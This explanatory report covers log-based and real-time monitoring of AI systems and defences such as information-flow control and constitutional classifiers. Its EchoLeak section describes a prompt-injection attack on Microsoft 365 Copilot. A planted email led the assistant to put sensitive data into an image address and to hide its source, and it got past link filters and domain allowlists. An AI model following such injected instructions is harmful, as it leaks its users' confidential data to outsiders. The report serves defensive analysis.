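# After-the-fact log analysis and real-time monitoring of AI systems

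## How log-based security monitoring works and what AI systems change

Security monitoring means recording what happens on an organisation's computers and checking the records for signs of misuse. Almost every computer system keeps a log of events such as requests, outputs, commands and logins. Large organisations send their logs to one place, where software searches them and alerts a person when something looks wrong, and the person decides what to do. By then the event has already happened, and an intruder who copied a file still has it. Monitoring therefore helps mainly by limiting how long an intruder has access and by showing how they broke in.

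Log-based monitoring was developed for people and conventional programs. Organisations now also apply it to AI systems, including chatbots that answer millions of questions a day and agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a database. It fits these systems awkwardly because the same question can produce a different answer each time, and a single answer or agent command can do lasting harm before anybody opens the log. Whether checking afterwards is enough depends on how quickly the harm occurs, how quickly someone notices, who or what can stop it, and how burdensome an earlier check would have been.

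### One event through a SIEM

Most log monitoring centres on security information and event management (SIEM) software, which gathers logs from many systems, correlates them and raises alerts. The fullest official description is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), which it issued jointly with agencies from several governments. The US National Security Agency announced the guidance as a co-publisher (NSA, 2025).

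Suppose somebody logs in to a company's database at 03:10 with an employee's password and exports the table of customers. The database server logs the time, the account, the network address and the command. The gateway that carried the connection also logs it. A small program on each machine forwards these log entries to a central store, usually through a buffer that holds them while the network is busy. Central storage also protects the evidence, because intruders often delete the logs on the machines they have entered. But the SIEM can analyse only the logs that reach it. In the guidance's example, a company forwards logs from 10 of its 12 directory servers (the machines that manage accounts and passwords), so the SIEM cannot detect what happens on the other two.

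Log lines arrive in different formats. One machine may label the network address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and one clock may run on local time and another on universal time. Normalisation translates them into common names and a common clock. Without it, the software cannot match the gateway's visitor to the same person in the database's records, and two halves of one attack can look harmless because they are not linked. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Log Analysis for Event Correlation in Zero Trust* (2025) treats normalisation as pivotal for correlation.

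The analysis uses rules and anomaly scores. A rule describes activity known to be suspicious, such as an export of more than 10,000 rows outside working hours. An anomaly score measures how far an event departs from normal activity, so an export that is routine for the billing department stands out when a designer's account performs it. According to the Australian guidance, a SIEM runs its queries in cycles or when an analyst needs them. A rule that runs every fifteen minutes can therefore leave the export unnoticed until 03:25.

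At that point the SIEM raises an alert, and an analyst has to judge whether it indicates an attack, a step called triage. The activity may have an innocent explanation, such as an employee travelling or a scheduled maintenance job. Under the guidance, security teams should have the authority to ask users about their behaviour, because the log alone often isn't enough to tell. If the analyst thinks the alert is real, they may disable the account and cut the connection. Some organisations automate this response with a SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response), which runs a prepared playbook of actions such as isolating the machine, blocking the traffic and revoking the password. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers such platforms usually unsuitable for organisations that lack an experienced security team, because a badly configured playbook can treat ordinary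 work as an attack and shut it down.

Two intervals measure how well this monitoring works. The detection delay is the time from a harmful event to its detection by a person or system, which for a SIEM is when it raises the alert. The response delay is the time from detection until the harmful activity stops, including any time the alert waits in a queue. In the example, if the analyst comes on shift at nine and disables the account at 09:10, the detection delay is 15 minutes and the response delay is 5 hours and 45 minutes, so a faster query would make hardly any difference to the total.

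Two error rates measure how well the analysis sorts events. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful events that it fails to flag. Adjusting the threshold to lower one rate usually raises the other. Because the two rates have different denominators, a monitor with a very low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if harmful events are rare enough. According to the Australian guidance, teams tend to collect too much data and apply rules that flag too many harmless events. Analysts then grow tired of the alerts and overlook a real one or reach it late.

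### From accounting records to devices that block

The idea of searching records for misuse is much older than the SIEM. In *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance*, the consultant James P. Anderson (1980) studied a customer's audit trails (logs kept for later inspection). *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on the subject, describes the customer as classified. The customer compiled these trails weekly or monthly from records that its mainframes kept for billing. Most of the reports went to data-processing staff and few to the people responsible for the data. The records were more useful for billing than for security. On some machines, they gave the number of pages moved between storage and processor but not whether a program had read or written them.

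Anderson proposed a program that would run once a day, when the accounting files changed over. It would pick out the users of interest, sort their records into sessions, and compare each session's length, volume of data and number of files with fixed limits and with that user's own history. Any value more than 2.58 standard deviations from the user's mean would go into an exception report for the security officer. On a normal distribution about 1 harmless session in 100 lies that far out by chance. (Anderson gives the share as five percent, which belongs to a cutoff of 1.96.)

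He also worked out a score for unusual hours. Take the number of times a user logged on in each hour of an ordinary day, A, and of the day under examination, B, and add up the squared differences:

score = Σ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)², for the 24 hours i = 1 to 24

Five users, each observed on two days about three weeks apart, scored 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41. With a suitable cutoff, the report would list the users who scored 107 and 41. Anderson acknowledged that the method can't identify abnormal hours for someone who is normally active at all hours.

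Anderson's ranking of insiders by how hard they are to find in the records is still useful. The masquerader is the easiest to find, because working under someone else's name changes that person's usual pattern of activity. A legitimate user who abuses his access may not change his pattern at all, and Anderson doubted that any statistical method could catch small abuses of this kind. The clandestine user is the hardest to find, because he has seized control of the machine and can keep his actions out of the records.

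Other researchers soon turned the proposal into working systems. In 1985 the research institute SRI, funded by the US Navy, began building a prototype called the Intrusion Detection Expert System, which combined statistical tests with rules. Dorothy Denning set out the general theory in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, presented at a conference in 1986 and published in a journal in 1987. In her model, the software keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, compares every new audit record with it, updates the profile and reports anomalies. Denning intended her system to run in real time, while Anderson's program ran daily, but both reported to a person.

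Wetmore (1993), in *Paradigms for the Reduction of Audit Trails*, observed that the developers of log-analysis packages expected a security officer to inspect the logs as well, but most administrators relied entirely on the package's conclusions. More than thirty years later, the Australian guidance still warns that security teams may come to depend on their SIEM's alerts. If they do, nobody looks for the events that the SIEM's rules miss.

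Security software next gained the ability to act on what it detected. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, defines an intrusion detection system as software that automates detection, and an intrusion prevention system as software that can also try to stop the incident. The two also differ in how they connect to the network. Enterprise Networking Planet's *Network Intrusion Prevention Buyer’s Guide* explains that a detection sensor typically receives a copy of the traffic through a network tap or mirror port, while the traffic itself passes through a prevention device. The prevention device can therefore hold back a packet or alter what passes. SC Media's *demistifying infosec intrusion prevention system* gives the example of a device that removes an infected attachment from an email and delivers the text.

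For brevity, NIST used one name for both intrusion detection and intrusion prevention systems. TaoSecurity's *Comment on Draft NIST Publications* (2006) had objected that the draft guide seemed to treat detection and prevention as equivalent functions. It said vendors had sold prevention products as a cure for false positives, although the products used the same inspection logic as the detectors. The objection is sound, because moving a detector into the path of the traffic doesn't make it more accurate. An error by a passive sensor wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but an error by a blocking device stops harmless traffic, as TechTarget's *The basics of network intrusion prevention systems* points out. Most such products therefore let administrators switch prevention on or off for each type of alert, so that they can block traffic where they trust the rule and only record it where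 they don't. NIST published a draft revision of the full guide, *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), in 2012, but later retired the draft without completing the revision.

### How soon the analysis runs, and whether the event waits

This history includes changes in both speed and position, which people often confuse. Anderson's program used batch analysis, which examines stored records at intervals, in its case a day's records at a time. A modern system can instead examine a stream of records, each as it arrives. Position determines whether the event has to wait for the analysis. In after-the-fact, or asynchronous, monitoring, a detector examines a copy of the event while the event goes ahead, whereas in an inline, or synchronous, check, a blocking device holds the event until it reaches a verdict. Speed and position vary independently, and all four combinations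 occur.

| | The event goes ahead | The event waits for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis at intervals | Anderson's daily exception report | A web comment that stays hidden until a moderator's next round |
| Analysis as each record arrives | A SIEM or SOAR platform fed by a live stream | An intrusion prevention device in the line |

The marketing phrase "real time" covers both entries in the bottom row, which causes a lot of confusion. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends real-time analysis so that teams can respond at once "rather than after the fact". In its own example, though, a user gains access to a resource through a role that should not have allowed it. The system logs the access, an automated engine reads the log entry from the stream, and a playbook locks the user out in near real time. The response is quick but still comes after the access, which is too late if the user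 needed only one look at the resource.

Fast after-the-fact monitoring can still help with prevention, because detecting one event can allow the next to be stopped. In 1980, Anderson suggested warning the security officer immediately if the failed logins from one terminal port passed a threshold. The system counts each failure after it happens, but the warning may arrive before a guess succeeds. This kind of monitoring works only when harmless or minor steps come before the serious harm.

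Inline checks are also limited by where they are placed. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) observe in *guardscope* that a control on an AI agent can check only the actions that pass through that point, whereas records from the kernel, the core of the operating system, cover nearly every action but contain none of the content.

### What changes when the output is a sample

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them, which is called sampling. If "paid" has a probability of 0.7 and "overdue" 0.2, the model will usually complete the same sentence with "paid" and sometimes with "overdue". Engineers call such a system probabilistic because its output is drawn from a probability distribution. This randomness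 affects monitoring in several ways.

A rare failure becomes a near certainty at scale. If a harmful output has probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs produce at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 10,000, a tester who tries the input 1,000 times has about a 9.5 percent chance of seeing the failure. The chance rises to 63 percent after 10,000 runs and to more than 99 percent after 50,000. A thousand trials without a failure rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. A service with a million outputs a day could stay just under that rate and still produce nearly 3,000 harmful outputs daily. Conventional software also has rare faults, but many of them depend on a particular input, and an engineer who finds that input can trigger the fault at will.

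Replaying the input may not work with a language model, because the model can produce a different output. The obvious cause is sampling, which can be turned off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Even then the results vary, as the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained in a September 2025 article quoted in jmason.ie's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The main reason, according to a passage from the same article reproduced in Willison (2025), is that the load on the server varies. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can alter the order in which the hardware adds long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference is enough to change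 which one the software picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

Engineers can remove this source of variation, but the model then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of the SGLang serving software in which the calculation no longer depends on the size of the batch. A seed attached to each request makes even random sampling repeatable. The average slowdown was about 34 percent, compared with the 61.5 percent that Thinking Machines Lab had reported for its own version. Investigators can therefore replay a language model if the operator was already running it in such a mode and stored the seed, the exact version of the model and all of its input. For an agent, that input includes the web pages and files it retrieved, which may have changed since. Most operators will find it simpler to store the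 output. A log that keeps only the request, as many web logs do, may leave an investigator unable to learn what the user saw.

The output is also text, and what makes it harmful is often its meaning. "Take two tablets every four hours" and "take four tablets every two hours" contain the same words, but the second dose is four times the first. A fixed rule can find a credit card number or a forbidden command, because these have a recognisable form, but it cannot tell those two sentences apart. Intrusion prevention systems have long had a milder version of this problem. SC Media's article says that they cannot interpret the logic of web applications, and so raise false alarms or miss attacks. Judging meaning in practice requires a person or another language model to read the output, and the model will make errors of its own.

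Existing security monitoring can still catch much of the harm that AI systems do. Its statistical methods exist because people behave irregularly. Anderson's users logged in at different hours on different days, so his program compared each of them with a distribution. The same methods can track the share of a chatbot's answers that trigger some test and detect changes in that share. Much of the harm also leaves ordinary traces. When an agent deletes a database, it issues a delete command, which the database logs in the same form as if an administrator had typed it. When an assistant leaks a document to a stranger's server, it makes a network request to an unfamiliar address. A SIEM with a suitable rule can flag either event.

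An agent's randomness alone is a weak argument against log analysis. A stronger one is that an agent usually works under a valid account, with access that somebody granted on purpose. Like Anderson's legitimate user, it can misuse that access without looking abnormal. Log analysis can also come too late, because even if it accurately flags the delete command within seconds, the tables are already gone.

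### What a delay costs

When a flaw causes harm again and again, a simple formula gives the price of waiting:

expected harmful events before a stop = event rate × harm probability × (detection delay + response delay)

If a chatbot produces 1 million outputs a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, it produces 100 harmful outputs a day, or about one every 14 minutes. If it takes a full day from the first harmful output to stop the cause, about 100 people receive a harmful answer, compared with about 2 if it takes 30 minutes.

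The detection and response delays add together, so shortening the longer one can prevent more harm. In the database example, detection took 15 minutes and response took 5 hours 45 minutes. For the chatbot, the same six hours would mean 25 harmful answers. Instant detection would prevent only one of them, while an analyst on the night shift might prevent more than twenty. With a nightly batch, the detection delay is likely to be the longer one, because a flaw that appears at a random moment waits half a day on average for the next run, and nearly a full day at worst.

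Misses delay detection, but the added delay can be short when harms are frequent. A monitor that misses half of the chatbot's harmful outputs will on average miss one before it catches one, which adds 14 minutes. A monitor that misses nine in ten will on average miss nine first, which adds about two hours. If harm keeps recurring, a mediocre monitor that runs continuously can detect it sooner than an excellent one that runs only at midnight.

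An inline check does not always stop more harmful outputs than after-the-fact monitoring. A check with a miss rate of 10 percent would let through 10 of the chatbot's 100 harmful outputs every day until somebody repaired the underlying flaw. After-the-fact monitoring with a total delay of 30 minutes would let about 2 through and then none, but only if the operator is able and willing to switch off the faulty feature. Operators hesitate to do so because taking a popular service offline is expensive.

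The formula leaves out the first harmful event because it counts only those that occur during the delay, which starts once the first has happened. Shortening the delay towards zero brings the number of later events towards zero but does not prevent the first. This hardly matters when a system gives a hundred bad answers, but it matters a great deal when an agent erases the only copy of a company's records or an assistant sends a confidential document to an outsider. In those cases the first event is the only one, so the delay does not affect the formula's result. A backup can make some of these cases recoverable. When the harm cannot be reversed, only a check that the action must pass before it takes effect can prevent it, and protection then depends on the check's miss rate.

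## EchoLeak: an assistant that could leak data in a single response

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It let an outsider obtain a company's internal data by sending one email to an employee. The attack worked when the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, even if they never opened the email or clicked on anything. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft disclosed it on 11 June 2025 under the number CVE-2025-32711. The public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists Microsoft's severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

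The attack used prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model reads so that the model follows them. Prompt injection is hard to find in logs because the attacker needs only ordinary sentences, with no malware or stolen password, and the assistant acts on them under the victim's own account.

### From an email to a leak

Copilot first searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats for material relevant to the question. It then gives a language model this material and the question as context. Outsiders cannot query a company's Copilot, but they can send email, which Copilot may place in the context beside confidential documents.

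*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account. Their email contained instructions for the model, worded as a request to the human recipient. It covered many workplace topics so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. The instructions were to put the most sensitive information in the model's context into the web address of an image, and not to mention the email as a source. When Copilot displayed the answer, the employee's browser tried to load the image and sent the information out in the request.

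The researchers had to get past three safeguards. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed the email. A filter that removed external links from answers didn't recognise links written in an alternative way. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request.

Accounts differ on what triggered the attack. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Copilot scans email in the background. Ravia says that Copilot retrieves the email when the employee asks a question, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public sources, gives the same account. This version is more reliable because Ravia worked on the attack. It also implies that the email could sit in a mailbox for days before any data left.

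### Four ordinary log entries

The steps of the attack determine roughly what each log would have held.

| Log | Entry | Why it looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery | A text-only message from an outside sender | Companies receive such messages all day |
| Document retrieval | Copilot retrieved several emails and files for an employee's question | The employee may read all of them, and retrieval is Copilot's job |
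| Model response | An answer that includes an image | Answers can contain images and links |
| Outbound request | The employee's browser requested an image from a Teams domain | The domain is on the approved list, and Teams traffic is constant |

A SIEM could connect these entries by user and time. A rule might flag any answer containing a web address with a long string of data, if Copilot also had an outside email in its context. But the SIEM would need the full text of the answer and a list of everything Copilot had retrieved, and security teams had little reason to write such a rule before they knew of the attack. The network log would be of limited help, because web traffic is encrypted and a gateway that doesn't decrypt it records only the Teams domain. The Teams service then contacted the attacker's server from Microsoft's network, so the customer's logs would not include that request.

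Even a perfect rule would have been too late for the first leak, because a browser usually requests an image within about a second of displaying the page. A rule that runs every 15 minutes would detect the request seven and a half minutes later on average. If an analyst then needed 20 minutes for triage, the attacker would have had the data for almost half an hour.

A quick alert could still limit repeated leaks. The email stays in the mailbox, and each question that retrieves it can leak different data, so an analyst can prevent later leaks by deleting it from every mailbox. Scanning stored mail could prevent the first leak if the scan ran before an employee asked a question that retrieved the email, but the scanner would have to detect an email that Microsoft's classifier had missed.

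The repair was the slowest part of the response. According to Goldman, Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said the total was five months, which he called very high for a flaw of this kind. Customers couldn't repair Copilot themselves, and Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Customers who received an alert during those months could only have deleted emails one at a time or switched the assistant off.

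### Whether anyone used the flaw

Microsoft told Fortune that Aim's report had allowed it to address the issue "before our customers were impacted". SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft's notice said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" three days after the disclosure. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence that anyone had targeted customers.

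These four statements agree, but they don't come from four independent investigations. Aim could not search Microsoft's records, and CISA's entry is a label that helps organisations decide which flaws to repair first. Microsoft was best placed to know, but its statement to Fortune does not describe which records it searched or how far back they went. A lack of customer complaints would prove little, because a victim would have seen at most a broken image.

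### Classifiers for injected instructions

Microsoft's classifier was an inline check that scored incoming text before the model could read it. If such a check works, it stops the attack at its earliest point. But office email is full of legitimate instructions. An outside auditor may well ask an employee to compile project files for compliance, and the attacker's email had the same form. Ravia adds that developers lack good collections of real injections to train classifiers on. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks, but it would also keep Copilot from reading more genuine mail.

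Attackers can also keep rewording the message. If a classifier misses 1 percent of wordings, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is about 63 percent. An attacker who learns from each failure will need fewer attempts. But ordinary mail monitoring may well detect a hundred similar emails from outside.

### Limits on where output may send requests

The attack also needed a way to send the data out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a comment with the same title as Ravia's article, notes that a dozen products had already had similar flaws. He uses "lethal trifecta" to describe a system with access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a channel for sending data out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft. An office assistant is of little use without private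 data or incoming email, so the channel is usually the easiest to remove.

The operator strips every link and image from the assistant's answers unless its destination is on a short approved list. The browser enforces its own list in case the first filter misses something. If the product needs outside images, the operator's server fetches them and refuses unapproved addresses. None of these steps requires deciding whether the text is malicious. Reddy and Gujral expect strict lists to stop leaks that need no click, and detectors on outgoing traffic to fail. They ran no experiments, so both expectations rest on their reasoning about the design.

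EchoLeak shows how such a rule can fail. The browser applied Microsoft's list exactly as written but still let the data out, because one approved service would forward requests to anybody. To be safe, a list must account for what each destination does with a request as well as who owns it. A similar problem appeared a year later in SearchLeak, another Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, which required the victim to click a link. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) warns that URL filters may have difficulty detecting that link because it is on a Microsoft domain.

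### Designs that track untrusted data

A more ambitious approach is to prevent malicious instructions from steering sensitive actions even when the model reads them. CaMeL, a design from 2025, does this with two language models. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, a privileged model turns the user's request into a short program that fixes which tools the agent will use and in what order. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but can't change the program. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that the software running the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every tool call (an action the agent requests, such as sending an email).

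Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a related design from Microsoft. FIDES attaches two labels to data. The integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the software combines data, the result takes the stricter labels. It is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the whole. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document, and Bob, Carla and Dev another, the readers of a joint summary are

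{Ann, Bob, Carla} ∩ {Bob, Carla, Dev} = {Bob, Carla}

Developers cannot reliably trace which part of a model's context influenced its output, so FIDES gives the output the combined labels of everything in the context. FIDES applies fixed rules before each tool call. A consequential action, such as a payment, may proceed only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. A message may go out only if all its recipients are allowed to read its contents.

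Applied naively, these rules would make an agent nearly useless, because a single outside email would make the whole context untrusted and block every later payment. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading it. Suppose a user asks the agent to add any meeting request in three emails to the calendar. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and can answer only yes or no. An attacker who controls an email can change that answer but can't use it to convey a new instruction. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the details into another variable, and the planning model passes them to the calendar unread.

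FIDES in its default form would not have fully covered EchoLeak. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless and check the rules only before tool calls, but in EchoLeak the reply carried the data. Keeping the email's text away from the planning model would have made the attack harder. To block it with a rule, the operator would have to treat a reply that loads an outside image as a message to that image's server. FIDES allows this check, and the rule on readers would then stop the reply.

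### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacks that try to divert the agent. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against an unprotected agent. A defence in which the model discards tools it doesn't need for the task let 20 through. With the fixed rules switched on, none succeeded, once the researchers had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. Without any attack, the agents completed these percentages of their tasks:

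| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

In the paper's headline comparison, FIDES completes 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent that also has the rules switched on. Across the four settings, it completes an average of 50 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent for the unprotected agent. Part of the loss comes from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, compared with 41 percent with GPT-4o. Better models can't eliminate the whole loss, because the rules block some tasks by design. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

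*SPA* (2026) also reports a substantial drop in completed tasks. It describes an agent that commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted data. Adding information-flow rules reduced successful attacks to zero in 949 runs, but tasks completed fell from 53 to 29 percent. Only four attacks had succeeded without the rules, all in the banking setting, because planning first had already prevented nearly all the others. Giving up 24 percentage points of task completion to stop four attacks may be right for an agent that makes payments, but is probably wrong for one that books restaurants.

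Other designs reduce task completion less. *Bounded Agents* (2026) limits each agent's permissions instead of tracking data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this lowered completion by 13.9 percentage points in its strict mode and 8.6 in its interactive mode. *APPA* (2026) lets an agent recover after the rules block a step. In one set of tests, it finished 69 to 77 percent of tasks without a successful attack, against 36 to 45 percent for a version of FIDES. Unprotected agents finished at least 90 percent, but 30 to 40 percent of the attacks on them succeeded. Without the recovery plans, completion on one benchmark dropped to 35 percent, so much of the loss seems to come from agents stopping the first time a step is blocked.

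*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that the loss grows with the number of tool calls in a task, and that confining sensitive tools to particular agents can reduce it. The first finding is discouraging for general-purpose assistants, which appeal to people because they can do long tasks that use many tools.

CaMeL has a better reputation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes its trade-offs as comparatively modest, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* credits it with stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. However, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which builds a similar agent on a formally verified interpreter, reports holes in CaMeL's defences and finds that some types of task can't be done without relaxing them.

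### Whether fixed rules avoid judging the text

One argument for these designs is that fixed rules suit probabilistic systems because they never have to judge what a text means, and this is partly right. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a component that may attempt anything and checks its actions from outside. Its example rule, which encodes Willison's trifecta, blocks a message to an outsider if untrusted input influenced the message and the message contains sensitive data. The decision depends on where the data came from, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the email, and it doesn't matter if the model responds differently on each run. The system kept attacks about as rare as information-flow control did while completing substantially more tasks.

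But people still have to exercise judgement earlier, when they write the labels and rules. Someone must decide, for example, whether a supplier's invoice counts as trusted. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. This gives a clear baseline, but a company labelling its own data doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. Two of the safeguards that failed in EchoLeak, the link filter and the list of domains, were also fixed rules. They were applied consistently but failed because the people who wrote them had overlooked a case.

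Rules that ignore meaning also can't separate good instructions from bad ones when both have the same form. In 14 of the difficult cases analyzed in *Bounded Agents*, or 78 percent, the attack required the same type of action as the legitimate task. If the user has asked the agent to change a scheduled payment, a rule about types of action won't reveal that an attacker chose the new account number. The rules also don't protect the content of an answer. An email can still cause the quarantined model to write a false summary, and because no tool call would expose it, a person or another system has to read the text to catch it.

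It therefore makes sense to close the outbound channel first, since an assistant loses little when it can't load images from untrusted servers. Information-flow rules are much more burdensome, but worthwhile where an agent can move money or send confidential files. Classifiers are useful for the harms that remain, but they aren't enough on their own against an attacker who can keep trying.

### Finding earlier victims

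None of these safeguards would show whether an attacker had used the flaw before Microsoft repaired it, but stored records could. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping prompts, the sources behind each answer and outgoing requests, with privacy protections. An investigator could then search old answers for images whose web addresses contain long strings of data, and check whether Copilot had retrieved an outside email each time. After finding one malicious email, the investigator could look for copies in every other mailbox. Each answer could have leaked only what was in the model's context, and the image's full web address contains the leaked data.

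This works only if the operator stored the answers, because Microsoft has since changed the product and replaying an employee's question wouldn't recreate the leak. The records must also go back far enough. A customer that kept 90 days of logs and learned of EchoLeak on 11 June 2025 could have searched back only to 13 March, but the researchers had a working attack in January. The customer would have depended on Microsoft's records for anything earlier and for the requests that left from Microsoft's own network.

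## Classifiers that stop a response while it is being written

A rule about outgoing links could have stopped EchoLeak because the harm depended on where the data went. Blocking outside addresses does nothing about answers that are harmful in themselves, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent. A chatbot usually finishes even a long answer in under a minute, so a periodic search of the logs would again come too late to stop it.

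Several AI companies therefore run streaming classifiers, models that score a response while another model is still writing it and can stop it partway. Detecting a problem and stopping the response can take as little as a fraction of a second, because no analyst has to review an alert first. The drawback is that software alone must decide whether to stop each response, based on unfinished text.

### Turning written rules into a classifier

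*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The paper concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. Someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions to make a chemical or biological weapon, so a jailbreak that works only once is much less useful to them.

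The "constitution" in the name is a plain-English list of content to block and content to allow. In the paper's chemical example, the blocked content includes how to purify restricted chemicals, and the allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry. Listing allowed content keeps the classifier from treating every mention of a chemical as a threat.

Anthropic then generates training examples from the list. A language model without safety training writes questions for each category and answers them, and another model removes accidental refusals. Software translates and paraphrases the results and combines some of them with known jailbreaks, so the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. The researchers also add harmless exchanges collected from contractors. They can cover a new danger by rewriting the list, generating new examples and retraining the classifier.

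The first version had two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt and can block it before the model answers. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and, after every token, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer.

Each training example has a single label for the whole answer, y, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. After token t the classifier produces a score sₜ between 0 and 1, and training penalises the gap between y and

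pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 by three quarters of the way through training. At the start, the classifier learns from its score at every token, which keeps training stable. By the end, only the highest score so far counts. This matches how the system works in use, where one score above the threshold ends the answer.

### What the first version achieved

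Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours altogether. They tried to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, but none of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it unusable as a product.

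An improved version used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of allowed content. In automated tests with jailbreaks left out of the training data, 86 percent of attempts succeeded against the model alone and fewer than 5 percent against the guarded model. The refusal rate on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the system needed 23.7 percent more computation. The refusal figure is fairly uncertain because it comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations and represents about 19 extra refusals. The human attackers had tested the prototype, so the evidence for the improved version comes mostly from automated tests.

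Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later mentioned that participants in a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues report none against the prototype, so that jailbreak was probably found in a different test.

### Whole exchanges and cheap probes

Some answers can only be understood together with the question. "Double the amount and leave it overnight" could come from a bread recipe or from dangerous instructions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which judges each part of the answer using the conversation so far. In Anthropic's tests, this halved the rate at which attackers found serious jailbreaks but needed 50 percent more computation than the earlier pair.

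To reduce the computation needed, the researchers added a smaller first classifier that screens every exchange and passes about 10 percent of them to the better classifier for a decision. The first classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal. Together with newer models and better engineering, this cut computation to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used. The newer second-stage classifier alone would have cut it to a third, so the two-stage design accounts for the smaller part of the reduction.

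The final system replaces the cheap classifier with something cheaper still. While a language model writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers for each token, which researchers call activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

pₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b)

Here aₜ is the activations at token t, w and b are the values the probe learns, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

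When the probe's score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers agreed more closely with each other than with the probe.

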